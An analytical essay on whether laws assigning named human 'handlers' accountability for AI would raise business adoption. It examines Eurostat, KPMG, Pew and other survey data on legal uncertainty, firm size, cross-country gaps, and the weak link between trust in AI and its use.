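Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms with at least ten workers why they don't use AI, and lets them give several reasons. In 2025, 70% of those that answered cited a lack of expertise, 54% cited unclear legal consequences, 53% cited worries about data protection, and 18% said AI was not useful to them, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at BCCI, Bulgaria's chamber of commerce.

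The 54% is limited support for a law that makes liability clearer, because Eurostat's question covers only firms that had considered AI and weren't using it, about 11% of the total. So about 6% of all firms cited unclear legal consequences. If a new law removed every legal doubt and all of those firms then adopted AI, the share of EU firms using it would rise from 20% to 26%. The real gain among them would be smaller, because many have other problems too. At least 24% of the firms that answered cited both legal doubts and a lack of expertise, since the two shares add up to 124%.

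About 69% of firms neither used AI nor had considered it, and the survey doesn't show why. Many may see no use for AI, and such firms are unlikely to consider it, so "not useful" is probably a more common reason than the results suggest. Legal worries may also have put off some of these firms, and firms that already use AI might use more of it if the law were clearer.

*Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives the 2025 answers as shares of all medium-sized and large firms, including those that never considered AI.

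| Reason for not using AI | Firms with 50–249 workers | Firms with 250 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Data protection and privacy | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Cost | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Not useful | 2.1% | 1.6% |

Legal uncertainty ranks behind skills but ahead of cost. Firms that never considered AI couldn't give the answer in the last row, so Markeviciute is wrong to conclude from it that most firms recognise AI's value. Comparing countries on this measure is just as risky. Denmark had the highest share of medium-sized firms citing a lack of expertise, at 15.4%, although it also has the EU's highest rate of AI use. Perhaps more Danish firms have considered AI and found out what they lack.

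"Unclear legal consequences" also covers more than liability for an AI system's mistakes. A firm might choose that answer because it is unsure about copyright, employment law or the AI Act itself. A handler law could settle who is responsible for errors without resolving those other doubts, or could add a new one about what counts as a competent handler. It could also worsen the most common problem, lack of expertise, because a firm that can't find anyone who understands AI well enough to install it will struggle to find someone qualified to supervise it.

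### Named owners and better results

Consultancies often recommend clear ownership of AI, and many also sell advice on how to arrange it. One of them, Pearl Meyer, surveyed 116 directors, executives and senior managers in the second quarter of 2026, in a study summarised in AI Pulse (2026). Only 34% of the top executives said it was consistently clear who made decisions about AI in their company. The sample is small, and the finding doesn't show that companies with clear ownership got better results.

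KPMG's statistical model links employees' trust in AI at work to how well their employer governs it through policies, training and a strategy. But the same people answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so an employee who likes AI may rate the employer's governance highly for that reason. KPMG also has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Even a survey that measured real results could mislead, because large firms are more likely to have both named owners and successful projects. Suppose a survey covers 100 large firms and 100 small ones, and that 80 of the large firms and 20 of the small ones have named owners. AI projects succeed in 60% of large firms and 30% of small ones, whether or not they have a named owner. Projects then succeed in 54 of the 100 firms with owners (48 large and six small) and 36 of the 100 without. The consultancy could truthfully report an 18-point advantage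 for firms with named owners, even though naming an owner made no difference.

These figures are invented, but large firms do use AI more than small ones. Eurostat's 2025 figures show that 55% of large EU firms used AI, against 17% of small firms (10 to 49 workers). According to AI World, the gap grew from 24 points in 2023 to 38 in 2025. Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026) reports a gap of 40 points in Germany in 2026. Comparing firms of similar size would remove much of this problem, though well-managed firms might still be better at both assigning responsibility and choosing projects.

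### Comparing countries

Countries with different accountability rules differ in the share of firms that use AI, as might be expected if strict rules slowed or sped up adoption, but so do countries with the same rules. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports Eurostat figures of 42% for Denmark, 38% for Finland, 8% for Poland and 5% for Romania. All four are subject to the AI Act, so the Act can't explain the 37-point gap between Denmark and Romania.

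Part of the gap may come from firm size. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, finds that small and medium-sized firms lag behind large ones in every country studied. Two imaginary countries could therefore have different overall rates of AI use even if firms of each size used AI as often as the EU average for that size. If 90% of the first country's firms were small, 8% medium-sized and 2% large, 19% of all its firms would use AI. If the shares in the second were 70%, 22% and 8%, 23% would. A researcher who saw only the overall rates might attribute the four-point difference to the second country's laws.

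But firm size explains only some of the real differences. Large Bulgarian firms are less likely to use AI (26%) than medium-sized firms across the EU (30%). Income probably matters too, since a tool that saves an hour's work is worth more where an hour's wages are €40 than where they are €12. A country with many software companies will also have more uses for AI than one with many building firms.

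Comparing Europe with the United States doesn't help much either. The US Federal Reserve found that 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to *Stanford AI Index 2026, LLM-assisted survey analysis, and AI adoption* (2026). That is close to the EU's 20%, although the EU has the more detailed AI law. Supporters of handler laws can't conclude from this that strict rules do no harm, because Europe's high-risk duties weren't yet in force, the two figures come from different surveys, and Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers. The Federal Reserve also found that 78% of the American workforce worked at firms that had adopted AI, so adoption looks much higher when measured by workers than by firms.

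Industries differ in more than their rules, which makes comparing them less useful. Finance is an obvious candidate for comparison because its managers often answer personally to a regulator, but Eurostat's adoption figures leave out the financial sector. Banks also have more data, money and repetitive paperwork than most firms, so if they used more AI than shops did, any of these differences could be the reason.

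High adoption may also be a cause of strict rules rather than a result of them. A government is more likely to write accountability rules once many firms use AI and some of them have caused trouble. Countries with strict rules would then have high adoption even if the rules had slowed it.

### Use without trust

According to Pew Research Center, the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although the earlier question was worded slightly differently. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% over the past year. These results don't fit well with the assumption, often made in the case for handlers, that people must trust AI before they will use it.

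KPMG found the same pattern in the 17 countries it surveyed in both 2022 and 2024. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees using it at work rose from 54% to 67%. Finland and Japan had the lowest trust of all 47 countries in the latest survey, at 25% to 28%. Yet Finnish firms are more than four times as likely to use AI as firms in Poland, where 41% of people trust it. The people who answer a survey about trust aren't necessarily the ones who decide what a firm buys.

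People who trusted AI more also tended to use it more. The correlation was 0.48, which means differences in trust account for about 23% of the variation in use. Some of that may arise because using AI successfully makes people trust it. Others have little choice about using AI. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required it, and 48% of daily users were worried about AI.

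The reasons people give for not using AI more suggest that a handler would help only a little. In the Eurobarometer survey, 39% named privacy or data protection, 36% incorrect information and 32% ethical problems or misuse, according to the European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026). A competent handler might catch some of the incorrect information but would do less to protect privacy.

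Most of this use is low-stakes, such as looking something up or drafting an email, where the user can ignore a bad answer. Trust could matter more when a mistake would be serious. But 20% of US adults told Pew Research Center that they get medical advice from chatbots. Medicine was also the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries KPMG surveyed. KPMG suggests that trust in doctors helps explain this. If so, it is a point in favour of handlers, at least where the handler belongs to a profession that people already respect.

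In other high-stakes uses, the person affected doesn't choose the system. A lender can use AI to assess borrowers who would object if asked. Only 24% of people in the Ada Lovelace Institute survey had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and only 18% had heard of its use in deciding who gets welfare benefits. Public distrust can slow such uses through complaints, lawsuits or elections, but the lender or benefits office makes the immediate decision. Adoption there depends more on whether the organisation expects to pay for mistakes, which may also be why banks keep AI agents out of their customers' accounts.
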